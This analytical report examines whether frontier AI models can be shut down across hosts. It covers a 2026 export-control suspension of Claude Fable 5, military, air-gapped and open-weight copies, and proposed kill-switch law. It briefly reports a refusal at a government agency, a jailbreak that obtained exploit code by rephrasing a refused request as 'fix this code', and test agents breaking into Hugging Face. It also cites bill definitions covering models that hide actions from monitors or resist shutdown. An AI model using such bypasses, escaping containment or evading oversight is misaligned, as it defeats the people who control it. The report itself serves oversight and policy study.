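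Because each company keeps its own catalog, one model can have several retirement dates. GitHub (2026) scheduled Claude Sonnet 4 for removal from Copilot on 1 May 2026, then moved the date to 6 May. GitHub (2026) also scheduled Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 for removal from Copilot on 1 September. On 7 October, Amazon still included all four in a list of Claude models on Bedrock, though the list doesn't prove that each model was still available. Copilot was also due to drop Gemini 3.1 Pro on 1 September, but Google was still offering a preview version to its own cloud customers in mid-November.

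Removal dates can differ even within one product. GitHub planned to remove Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Copilot in September but let individual subscribers on annual plans keep it.

So a host can make a model unavailable to its customers through an ordinary administrative change. Retirements are weak evidence of how fast a host could do this in an emergency, because companies give customers weeks or months to switch. The different retirement dates aren't evidence that coordination is hard either, since nobody was trying to coordinate.

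AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists 9 June 2027 as the earliest date for a normal retirement of the model, with a wind-down period of at least six months. Google Cloud's earliest date is 8 June 2027. However, customers lost access to the model three days after its release.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

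Fable 5 went on sale through all three big clouds on the same day. The AWS News Blog listed two Bedrock regions for it, Northern Virginia and Stockholm (Channy, 2026). The separate Claude Platform on AWS offered it to customers on four continents. Gerstenhaber (2026) announced it for Google Cloud in *Claude Fable 5*. Microsoft announced it for Foundry, and it was also available in Copilot.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive under US export controls, the rules that limit which foreigners may receive sensitive technology. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

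The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone, which was easier than restricting access by nationality.

Even with more time, Anthropic would have struggled to apply a nationality rule on other companies' clouds, because a cloud account usually identifies a business, not the person typing. *Total Recall*, a commentary by the analyst firm Forrester, points out that Anthropic would have had to ensure that its customers, and the partners that host or resell the model, also kept foreigners out. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, written for clients by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality.

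The government acted because of a report from Amazon, which was also Anthropic's host, reseller and investor. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Forrester, the security specialist Katie Moussouris said the method was to ask the model to "fix this code" after it had refused to review the code for security problems.

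The government's letter didn't explain its concern in detail. One plausible worry is that, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, a bypass that removed enough of Fable 5's safeguards might give any customer something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Anthropic disputed that this had happened. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company would comply but called the matter a misunderstanding. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but if they are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this particular ability from anyone.

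### When each route closed

Public notices and one programmer's test give a partial timeline. All times are Eastern. IsDown (2026) appears to give its times in Universal Time, four hours ahead, since it labels the Claude notice that way in a separate list of incidents.

IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) records Anthropic's first status notice, covering the Claude website and the API, at 8:50 pm, three and a half hours after the order. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) noted at 9:01 pm that he could still use Fable 5 through the website and Claude Code. He then ran a script that sent the API a short greeting about once a minute. The script got an answer just before 9:58 pm and an error at 9:59 pm, with a message to use Opus 4.8.

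Amazon's notice came in between, at 9:26 pm according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), which lists it under Northern Virginia although it applied to all regions. AWS wrote that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" to both models for all users. Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* confirms the wording. This is good evidence that the government wrote to Anthropic, Anthropic asked Amazon, and Amazon cut off access on its own service.

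AWS didn't say exactly when Bedrock stopped serving Fable 5. The best clue is a notice from APIYI (2026), a reseller that was getting the model through Bedrock. At 10:25 pm, APIYI told customers that it had paused the model because AWS had paused calls to it. A small reseller's notice is weak evidence, but the timing fits.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5:21 pm, 12 June | Anthropic receives the order | Anthropic |
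| 8:50 pm | Anthropic posts a suspension notice | IsDown |
| 9:01 pm | Website and Claude Code still work for one user | Willison |
| 9:26 pm | AWS announces the withdrawal in all regions | IsDown |
| 9:59 pm | Claude API refuses the same user | Willison |
| 10:25 pm | Reseller reports that Bedrock calls have stopped | APIYI |
| 12 June, no hour given | GitHub suspends Fable 5 in Copilot | GitHub |

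The model's suspension and return are harder to date on Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Google's release notes record the launch of Fable 5 but not its suspension or return. The best evidence that the model became unavailable on both clouds is Anthropic's promise on 30 June to "re-enable access" on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry.

Access to Fable 5 probably ended differently on Google's cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Google was managing Claude inside its own systems in June, so it presumably had to shut off access itself, as Amazon did. Foundry's Azure-hosted version didn't include Fable 5 when it opened at the end of June, so Foundry was probably offering the model through the "hosted on Anthropic" route, which Anthropic could close by itself.

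Gateways and resellers needed no separate order. Vercel, a web hosting company, told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it didn't know if or when the model would return. Netlify, a similar company, posted a notice at 4:25 am on 13 June that requests to Fable 5 were failing because Anthropic had suspended it, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). A gateway without its own copy of the model can only pass requests along, so its service fails when the operator behind it stops answering them. A shutdown plan can therefore leave out most of the companies that advertise a model if it covers every operator.

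### How fast could it have been?

Willison's access to the API lasted for

9:59 pm − 5:21 pm = 4 hours 38 minutes

after the order reached Anthropic. That is a measurement of one account on one service, and other customers may have lost access earlier or later. Anthropic hasn't published how it spent the time. It had to interpret a letter that gave few reasons, decide that a partial ban was impossible, and contact the hosts on a Friday evening. The technical change may have taken only a small part of the total.

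Other evidence suggests that software can act much faster. The faulty update at OpenAI in December 2024 reached hundreds of clusters in 29 minutes. In November 2026, OpenAI claimed that its Control Room system can stop research inference within 35 seconds, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026).

The four and a half hours it took to shut the model down was fast enough for an export rule. It would be slow if someone were trying to get the model out, because an operator with suitable chips could have a new copy running elsewhere before then. To stop copies from spreading, the people ordering the shutdown would need to make most of their decisions in advance.

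### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic's other models stayed on sale throughout. GitHub said Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 were unaffected, and AWS and Vercel gave their customers similar assurances. The data centers also kept running, and the order did not require hosts to switch off any chips.

Anthropic's error message suggested moving to Opus 4.8, and some of Fable 5's users presumably did. IsDown lists elevated errors on Opus 4.8 at 10:03 pm on 12 June, four minutes after Willison lost access. The extra traffic might have caused them, but IsDown also lists faults on Opus models on most days that week.

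Claude became easier to buy while its newest version was unavailable. Claude in Microsoft Foundry became generally available on 29 June, and Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) notes the contrast. A day later, Google added a new model, Claude Sonnet 5.

Fable 5 itself very likely kept running during the suspension. In that time, Anthropic trained a new safety filter, known as a classifier, to block the technique in Amazon's report. It says the filter succeeds in more than 99 percent of cases, and it describes the answers the model can still give in the rest. Somebody almost certainly had to run the model to learn what those answers were. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards. The order barred only foreign nationals, so American staff could lawfully do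 this work.

On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations, and Anthropic restored it for them. From then on, copies of the model underlying both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were definitely serving outside customers, though Fable 5 was still unavailable. Anyone shutting down a model would have to name every product built on its weights, or identify the weights themselves.

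Status pages are a poor guide to the suspension. Pingoru's *Is Anthropic down?* counts it as a 19-day incident, Anthropic's longest in a year, but IsDown's copies of the Anthropic and AWS notices are both labelled "minor". Netlify marked its own incident as resolved on 15 June, more than two weeks before Anthropic restored the model, apparently just to close the notice.

### The return

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic announcement quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own service on 1 July and promised to bring it back on the three clouds "as quickly as possible". Mythos 5 returned only to approved organizations, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for the rest of the Glasswing partners.

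The best record of Claude Fable 5's return to another company's cloud is *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), from Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Claude. In it, an engineer describes sending requests at 2:50 am Eastern time on 1 July. A request under the American inference profile got an answer in two and a half seconds. Requests under the global profile failed, with an internal error from Virginia and an error about data-retention settings from Tokyo. A newer way of calling Bedrock returned "does not exist" in all five regions he tried.

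So Bedrock was partly back within hours, perhaps as early as Anthropic's own service, for which Anthropic gave a date but no hour. Some of the errors may have come from the engineer's settings, so his test can't show that the global profile was down for everyone. Copilot also had the model again on 1 July, according to a repost of a message from GitHub (2026). Google lists Fable 5 as generally available, so it returned there at some point, but neither Google's release notes nor Anthropic's announcement gives the date. The return date for Foundry is missing too.

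Bedrock's catalog had also changed. On 10 June it listed the model as active in Northern Virginia and Stockholm. On 1 July it listed Northern Virginia, Ohio, Oregon, Ireland and Tokyo, but not Stockholm. A region in the catalog may only forward requests, so this doesn't prove that Amazon had put copies in the new regions. But Amazon was evidently able to widen the model's availability within a day of the government's decision, so either it had kept the weights during the suspension or it got them again very quickly. Both possibilities fit a withdrawal of access much better than a deletion.

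### What made the withdrawal work

The Fable 5 suspension is the clearest evidence so far that a model can be closed to the public without visiting each site. The government dealt with one company, and customers lost access to the model through both that company's service and the big clouds. If the model had been in thirty Bedrock regions instead of two, AWS could have posted the same notice. Cutting off access depended on how many companies operated copies. Under the arrangements described earlier, there were three: Anthropic, Amazon and Google.

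All three had reasons to cooperate. Anthropic disagreed with the order but treated it as binding. Amazon's report had prompted the order, and refusing would have put Amazon in conflict with the US government and Anthropic. If Amazon had refused, Anthropic could have closed its own service but probably not Bedrock.

It was also an unusually easy model to withdraw. Anthropic described it as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but it had been out for only three days. Forrester thinks most businesses hadn't yet built anything important on it, and doubts they suffered much. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would do far more damage, and the companies would have more reason to delay or to fight the order in court.

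The ease of the withdrawal is also a risk, because an official who misjudges a danger can cut off every customer in the world as quickly as one who is right. Anthropic argued that under the same standard nobody could release a new frontier model, because every developer's safeguards have some narrow weakness. It has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for rating the severity of a bypass. The rating would depend on how much new ability the bypass gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. For the worst cases, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. A government could then ask for countermeasures instead of a withdrawal, but it would again depend on the developer's cooperation.

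## Which copies would an order to the developer miss?

An order to Anthropic would miss every copy of Claude that Anthropic can't reach over a network, unless whoever runs that copy agreed to stop it. Anthropic has no access to the copies on Bedrock, but Amazon withdrew Fable 5 when Anthropic asked. Other copies have operators with less reason to cooperate, or operators nobody can identify.

The best-documented of these copies run on the US military's classified networks, because a lawsuit made Anthropic and the Pentagon explain to a court who controls them. Much less is publicly known about models on customers' own premises and in separately run national clouds. Nobody can list all the copies of an open-weight model, and stolen copies are even harder to trace.

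### Claude on classified military networks

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the arrangement. Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. The Pentagon and the cloud providers then test it on prompts that imitate the intended work, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. Once the model is in use, Anthropic can't see what the military asks it.

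Anthropic also has less influence over these copies than over the ones it sells commercially. On commercial Claude, safeguards scan for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's monitor scores prompts for risk, but it can't change the model's behavior, and Anthropic can't read the scores. Anthropic's usage policy is only a contract term. If the Pentagon broke it, Anthropic could complain or perhaps sue, but the model would keep running.

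The lawsuit arose from that policy. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems.

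Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company believed the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. He also thought the model might contain back doors.

Anthropic told the courts that it has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" and that its staff can't log in to alter a running model. It repeated this in an April brief to a federal appeals court in Washington, according to *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026). Two Anthropic executives gave the technical explanation in declarations. A deployed model doesn't change on its own, and Anthropic can't update it the way a company updates ordinary software. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the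 Pentagon has to test and approve before it replaces the old one.

### What the government conceded

The government's position changed within a week. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, on 24 March, omitted that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model.

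At a hearing the same day, government lawyer Eric Hamilton did not dispute that Anthropic cannot alter Claude once it is on government systems. According to S&P Global, the government also conceded it had no evidence that Anthropic could update the model without the Pentagon's consent, though it said an audit was under way. Judge Rita Lin asked why a supplier's questions should make anyone suspect it of building in a kill switch.

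By the summer, the government was arguing that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". It did not claim that the audit had found anything malicious. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She treated it as undisputed that the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model.

Anthropic's lack of control over these systems is undisputed but not proven. Lin relied on declarations from Anthropic's own executives, and the company had an obvious interest in denying any control. But the Pentagon, which runs the systems, had just as strong an interest in finding a back door, and five months after the hearing it still hadn't offered evidence of one. That makes it unlikely that Anthropic has an ordinary remote control.

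The government's remaining worry was that Anthropic might "poison" a future version before delivering it. Training shapes how a model behaves, and testers could miss a hidden flaw. But such a flaw would be of little use for a shutdown. Anthropic would have to train it into the model before delivery, so an order that arrived afterward would be too late. The flaw would also have to get past the Pentagon's tests, and someone would then have to trigger it on a closed network.

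### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic had to fight two supply chain risk designations because the Pentagon used two laws. The law in Lin's case defines such a risk as something an "adversary" might do. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a system. The majority thought Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after deployment (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026).

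So the second ruling doesn't support the idea of a kill switch. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. On the evidence in the California case, an "update" would be a whole new model that the Pentagon could refuse to install.

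Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the majority also relied on a case in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. This appears to be a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. A refusal like this comes from training or from the safeguards around a model. It is a problem for a user who needs an answer, but it doesn't give the developer a way to switch off a copy.

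One of the three judges dissented because she thought the second law also required malicious intent. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later the court had not yet decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. The outcome will affect whether the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic, but it won't give Anthropic control over the copies the Pentagon already has.

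### Who can stop a military copy?

A copy that Anthropic can't reach still has an operator. On a classified network, the operator could be the Pentagon, a contractor or a cloud provider, depending on the system. That operator can stop the copy, as Amazon can on Bedrock.

The Pentagon itself gave such an order on 5 March, when its chief information officer told all parts of the department to remove Anthropic's products from their systems and networks within 180 days. The deadline would have been 1 September, but Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures later in March. Mondaq gives the Pentagon's later deadline for ending all work with Anthropic as 30 September. Neither deadline shows how much was removed, and removing a product from a network doesn't guarantee that every backup of its weights is gone.

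Hegseth called Anthropic a national security risk and, in the same post, required it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The long deadline probably reflects how much the military depended on Claude. Civilian agencies that needed Claude less moved much faster, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The government's personnel office said it had immediately blocked access, and the agency that runs USAi, a shared AI service for federal employees, suspended Anthropic's models the same day. The Treasury removed them from its systems within about a week. These agencies mostly cut off their own users, which is easier than finding and deleting copies.

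In an emergency, the US government could order its own military to stop the classified copies, so Anthropic's lack of access would hardly matter. Persuading commanders to give up a tool in the middle of an operation would be harder. A foreign government would have no practical way to reach these copies.

An order to Anthropic would directly stop some of the copies that serve the US government, but stopping others would require Amazon's help. The disease control agency used the ordinary commercial model, and Claude for Government had the same errors as Anthropic's other services in the February 2026 outage. Amazon lists Claude Opus 5 in its two GovCloud regions, where Amazon would presumably be the operator.

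Other developers may have different arrangements. OpenAI agreed to supply its technology to the military after the Pentagon canceled Anthropic's $200 million contract, according to *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026), an Associated Press report republished by the television station WJXT. The declarations in Anthropic's lawsuit describe only Claude. Whether OpenAI could stop a military copy of GPT depends on how the Pentagon installed it and who runs it.

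### Models on customers' own premises

Some companies and governments want a frontier model in their own buildings, usually to avoid sending secret or regulated data to a public cloud. The developer or the cloud company may still manage the equipment remotely if it stays connected. But if it is air-gapped, meaning cut off from outside networks, nobody outside can send it a command.

Google sells both kinds under the name Google Distributed Cloud, and it made Gemini generally available on the air-gapped version in August 2025. This weakens the earlier claim that one company could mostly stop Gemini by itself. Google could shut down every copy in its own data centers, but it would have to ask each air-gapped customer, or the contractor running the equipment, to shut down the rest.

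Gemini is a family of models, and an air-gapped customer gets a new version only when someone brings it into the closed system and installs it. An old version can also keep running on a customer's premises after Google has retired it and removed it from the public catalog. An order that named only the latest Gemini would miss those copies. Google hasn't published how many air-gapped installations run Gemini, or which versions they use.

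A developer could keep some control by preparing in advance, for example by supplying software that stops working without a new digital key each month. The developer could then stop a copy by withholding the next key, even if the copy had no network connection. This would be slow, since a copy with a fresh key could run for weeks, and a customer with enough skill and full control of the machines might disable the check. The software could also stop working at a bad moment for a hospital or an army. Military customers seem especially unlikely to accept this arrangement, given how strongly the Pentagon reacted to the mere possibility of a kill switch.

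When a customer runs a licensed model on rented machines, as in Colgan and colleagues' scenario, the host could cut the customer off if it knew which machines were running the model. But from outside, those machines may look like any other rented servers.

### Sovereign clouds

A sovereign cloud is one that a company runs separately from its normal service so that a country or group of countries can keep control over its data and operations. Amazon opened the AWS European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026. It has its own accounts and European staff, and Amazon designed it to keep working even if it loses its connection to the rest of the world.

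Bedrock runs Claude, but the available evidence doesn't show that this cloud does. AWS has put Bedrock's documentation on the sovereign cloud's website, but the text is written for Amazon's cloud in general and warns that services may differ in the sovereign region. One of its lists names 35 regions where customers can set up their own inference profiles, all of them ordinary commercial or GovCloud regions.

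The sovereign cloud may still have a frontier model, because AWS may have reused its general documentation without adding the new region. But a Bedrock page on the sovereign cloud's website isn't evidence that Claude or GPT runs there. For now, a count of Claude's hosts should leave this cloud out or mark it as unconfirmed.

GovCloud is a better example of a separate cloud with a frontier model, since AWS lists Claude Opus 5 there. Both clouds show why a shutdown plan needs to list sovereign clouds separately. If Amazon offered Claude in its European sovereign cloud, Anthropic would have to ask Amazon to stop serving it, as on Bedrock, and staff whose job is to keep that cloud under European control would carry out the request. They might well act at once, but a notice that covered "all regions" of Amazon's main cloud might not include theirs.

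### Open-weight models

An order to the developer is least effective against an open-weight model. Moonshot AI could close its own service for Kimi K3 and take the weights off the internet, and cloud companies could remove the model from their catalogs. But anyone who had already downloaded the weights could still run the model, change it, or pass it to someone else, and nobody has a list of all these people.

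Old downloads also keep their value as long as suitable chips are available. Hyperstack's four servers for Kimi K3 cost $64 an hour, so renting them for a 30-day month would cost

$64 × 24 × 30 = $46,080.

This is too expensive for most hobbyists but cheap for a company, a criminal group or a government. Most people who run a model of this size will have to rent the many advanced chips it needs, which gives hosts some control. A large host could stop the copies it recognized. Smaller open models need less equipment, so more of them will run on machines that no cloud company can see.

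How much this matters depends partly on how good the open models are. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Developers have released many models of both kinds since then, so the gap may have changed. The estimate also relies on benchmark scores, and some open models do better on benchmarks than in everyday work, so the practical gap could easily be longer.

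If open-weight models are still only months behind closed ones, stopping a closed model everywhere would help a great deal against a fault peculiar to that model, or against a group that depended on it for a campaign already under way. It would help less if the danger was a general ability, such as finding software flaws, because an open-weight model might soon offer something similar, and no developer could withdraw it.

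### Stolen weights

A thief who took a closed model's weights and had suitable chips could operate the model without the developer's services. The stolen copy would be unaffected even if the developer deleted every copy it had and persuaded every host to do the same.

Stolen weights are easier to stop than open weights in a few ways. Perhaps only a few people have the file, and they have a reason not to share it or advertise what they are doing. A legitimate host would probably remove a stolen copy if it discovered one, but may not object to a customer running an open model. The thief also needs inference software that works with the model, and the developer may never have released any.

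An order to the developer could miss stolen copies, because the developer might discover a theft months later or never. It also couldn't tell from its own records how many times someone had duplicated the stolen file. Even after stopping every copy it knows of, the company can't promise that none is left.

The table sets out who could stop each kind of copy. "Remotely" refers to a command from outside the place where the model runs.

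| Kind of copy | Who can stop it | Can they do it remotely? | How well is the number known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on classified US military networks | The Pentagon, or the contractor or cloud provider that runs it | Anthropic can't; the operator may be able to from elsewhere on the closed network | Court documents confirm that copies exist, but no count is public |
| Gemini on air-gapped premises | The customer or its contractor | No | The product is public, but the number of installations isn't |
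| Closed model licensed to a customer on rented machines | The customer, or the host if it can identify the machines | Usually yes, but not necessarily by the developer | No public count |
| Frontier model in a sovereign cloud | The staff who run that cloud | Probably, by those staff | Claude Opus 5 is listed in GovCloud; no frontier model is confirmed in the AWS European Sovereign Cloud |
| Open-weight model | Each operator, or its host; nobody can stop them all | Only for an operator's or host's own machines | Unknown, and it can grow at any time |
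| Stolen weights | The thief, or a host that discovers the copy | The developer can't; a host may be able to | Unknown, possibly even to the developer |

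## Which governments can order a shutdown?

The United States is the only government that could plausibly order Claude or GPT to stop everywhere, because the companies that train these models and nearly all the companies that run them are American. But Congress has never passed a law for that purpose. In June 2026, the government used export controls against Fable 5. As of early December, the bills that would let the federal government or California order a shutdown directly had not become law.

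### Companies, buildings and markets

A government with power over a company can give it orders about the copies of an AI model it runs in other countries. Amazon's managers and much of its property are in the United States, so it would risk heavy penalties if it defied an American court. Its engineers could send a stop command to Frankfurt or Mumbai as easily as to Virginia, and they wouldn't need permission from Germany or India.

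A shutdown order could reach foreign data centers through the company that controls them, an approach Congress has already taken to stored data. Microsoft once refused to hand over emails it kept in Ireland, arguing that an American warrant didn't reach them. The CLOUD Act of 2018 then required American providers to produce data they control, wherever they keep it, though the law covers only disclosure.

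A country where none of these companies is based mainly has authority over the buildings within its borders. In March, for example, the fire department in the United Arab Emirates cut the electricity at one of Amazon's damaged sites there, but it could not have ordered a site in Ohio to shut down.

Any country can also bar a service from its market. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks, while people in other countries kept using it.

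Closing data centers affects different people than banning sales does. If Germany closed every data center in Frankfurt, Germans could still use Claude through copies elsewhere. If it instead banned the sale of Claude to Germans, a copy in Frankfurt could still answer requests from Brazil.

### US export controls

The June order was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig. These controls also cover "deemed exports", in which a foreigner receives the technology inside the United States, so the order could apply to Anthropic's foreign staff. The law firm warns that the rules can also cover a company's internal software if it passes foreign employees' requests to a controlled model. Most large customers have some foreign staff, so an order like this also affects how American businesses use the model internally.

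Export controls, though, have serious gaps as a way to stop a model. The June order restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5 but left its running copies alone, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't check nationality. If companies add the checks that Greenberg Traurig advises them to consider, the next such order might cut off only foreigners. The rules also generally exempt software that its maker has already published, so they are a poor tool against open-weight models.

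The US government has no general power to approve models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes President Trump's executive order of 2 June, under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licenses or permits.

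### The EU AI Act

The European Union has more direct power over models, but only in its own market. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model, such as Claude or GPT, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. If a provider doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

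A fine that large would put pressure on a developer's whole business, but Anthropic could comply by refusing European customers. The copies of its models in American and Asian data centers would keep serving everyone else. The provider is normally the developer, so Article 93 also gives the Commission no obvious way to order Amazon to do anything about the copies it runs.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

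Two members of the House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would create a shutdown power. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it meets three conditions:

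- It operates such a system, or another system that incorporates it.
- It offers the system to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it took in at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, would do the work, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*.

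The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It doesn't define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference. When writing its rules, DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving dependent services to an earlier version.

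Under the bill, a company that receives an emergency order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the technical records of what the system did. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents this as a way to learn from failures. The bill does not provide for deleting a model, and because the company keeps the weights, it could restart the model even after a complete shutdown.

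### When the department could act

DHS could issue an emergency order only after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind of incident is unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. Other kinds count even if no one is harmed, including interference with a lawful instruction to shut a model down, a model hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, and a loss of control, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

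Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count, and this exception could exclude both cases the sponsors use to justify the bill. In July, agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems a company offers to others. DHS could reply that the test ended when the agents got out, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment.

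Fable 5 is a harder case for the sponsors. Amazon's researchers found the way around its safeguards by testing the model, and nobody reported deaths or damage. DHS might therefore have had no power to act in June, even though Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly".

Once DHS issued an order, the company would have to carry it out, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then have to verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. An outside check would be useful because a model that has stopped answering customers may still be running inside the company.

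The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider. DHS would then have five days to answer, and no reply would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Asking DHS to reconsider would not suspend the order, so unless a court stepped in, a mistaken order could keep a model offline for seven days before the company had an answer.

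For defying an emergency order, DHS could fine a company up to $20 million a day, after notice and the chance of a hearing. The limit for other violations is $2 million a day. Anthropic's spending on computing in the second quarter of 2026 works out at

$5.6 billion ÷ 91 days ≈ $62 million a day,

so the highest fine would add about a third to that bill. A company that was determined to keep its model running could afford this for some time. A civil case by the Attorney General would be a more serious threat, because people who disobey a court order can go to jail for contempt.

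### Would it cover a cloud company?

Amazon would probably be a covered entity for Claude on Bedrock, even though it didn't train the model. The definition depends on who operates a system and offers it to others, and Amazon does both. The revenue test is harder to check from outside. But nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so Amazon's share may well exceed $500 million a year.

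| Company and role | Does it operate the model? | Would the bill cover it in this role? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on its own service | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, running Claude on Bedrock | Yes | Probably, depending on revenue |
| Google, running the Claude service it manages | Yes | Probably, depending on revenue |
| Microsoft, selling Claude on Azure hardware | No, but Foundry may count as a system that incorporates it | Unclear |
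| SpaceX, renting chips to Anthropic | No | Probably not |
| A small firm running Kimi K3 on rented servers | Yes | No, because its revenue is too low |

The bill leaves out companies that only rent out chips, so if Anthropic ignored an order, DHS couldn't use the bill to make SpaceX take back the Colossus chips. A court order against Anthropic might bind companies that knowingly helped it disobey, but that would take a separate case.

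The revenue test may have another gap. The $500 million has to come from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that means a single model, a new model would have no revenue from the year before, and the bill wouldn't cover even its developer until the following January at the earliest. Under that reading, the bill wouldn't have applied to Fable 5, which was three days old when the government acted. If "technology" means Claude as a whole, there is no gap. DHS could settle this when it updates the definitions, but Congress would do better to fix the wording.

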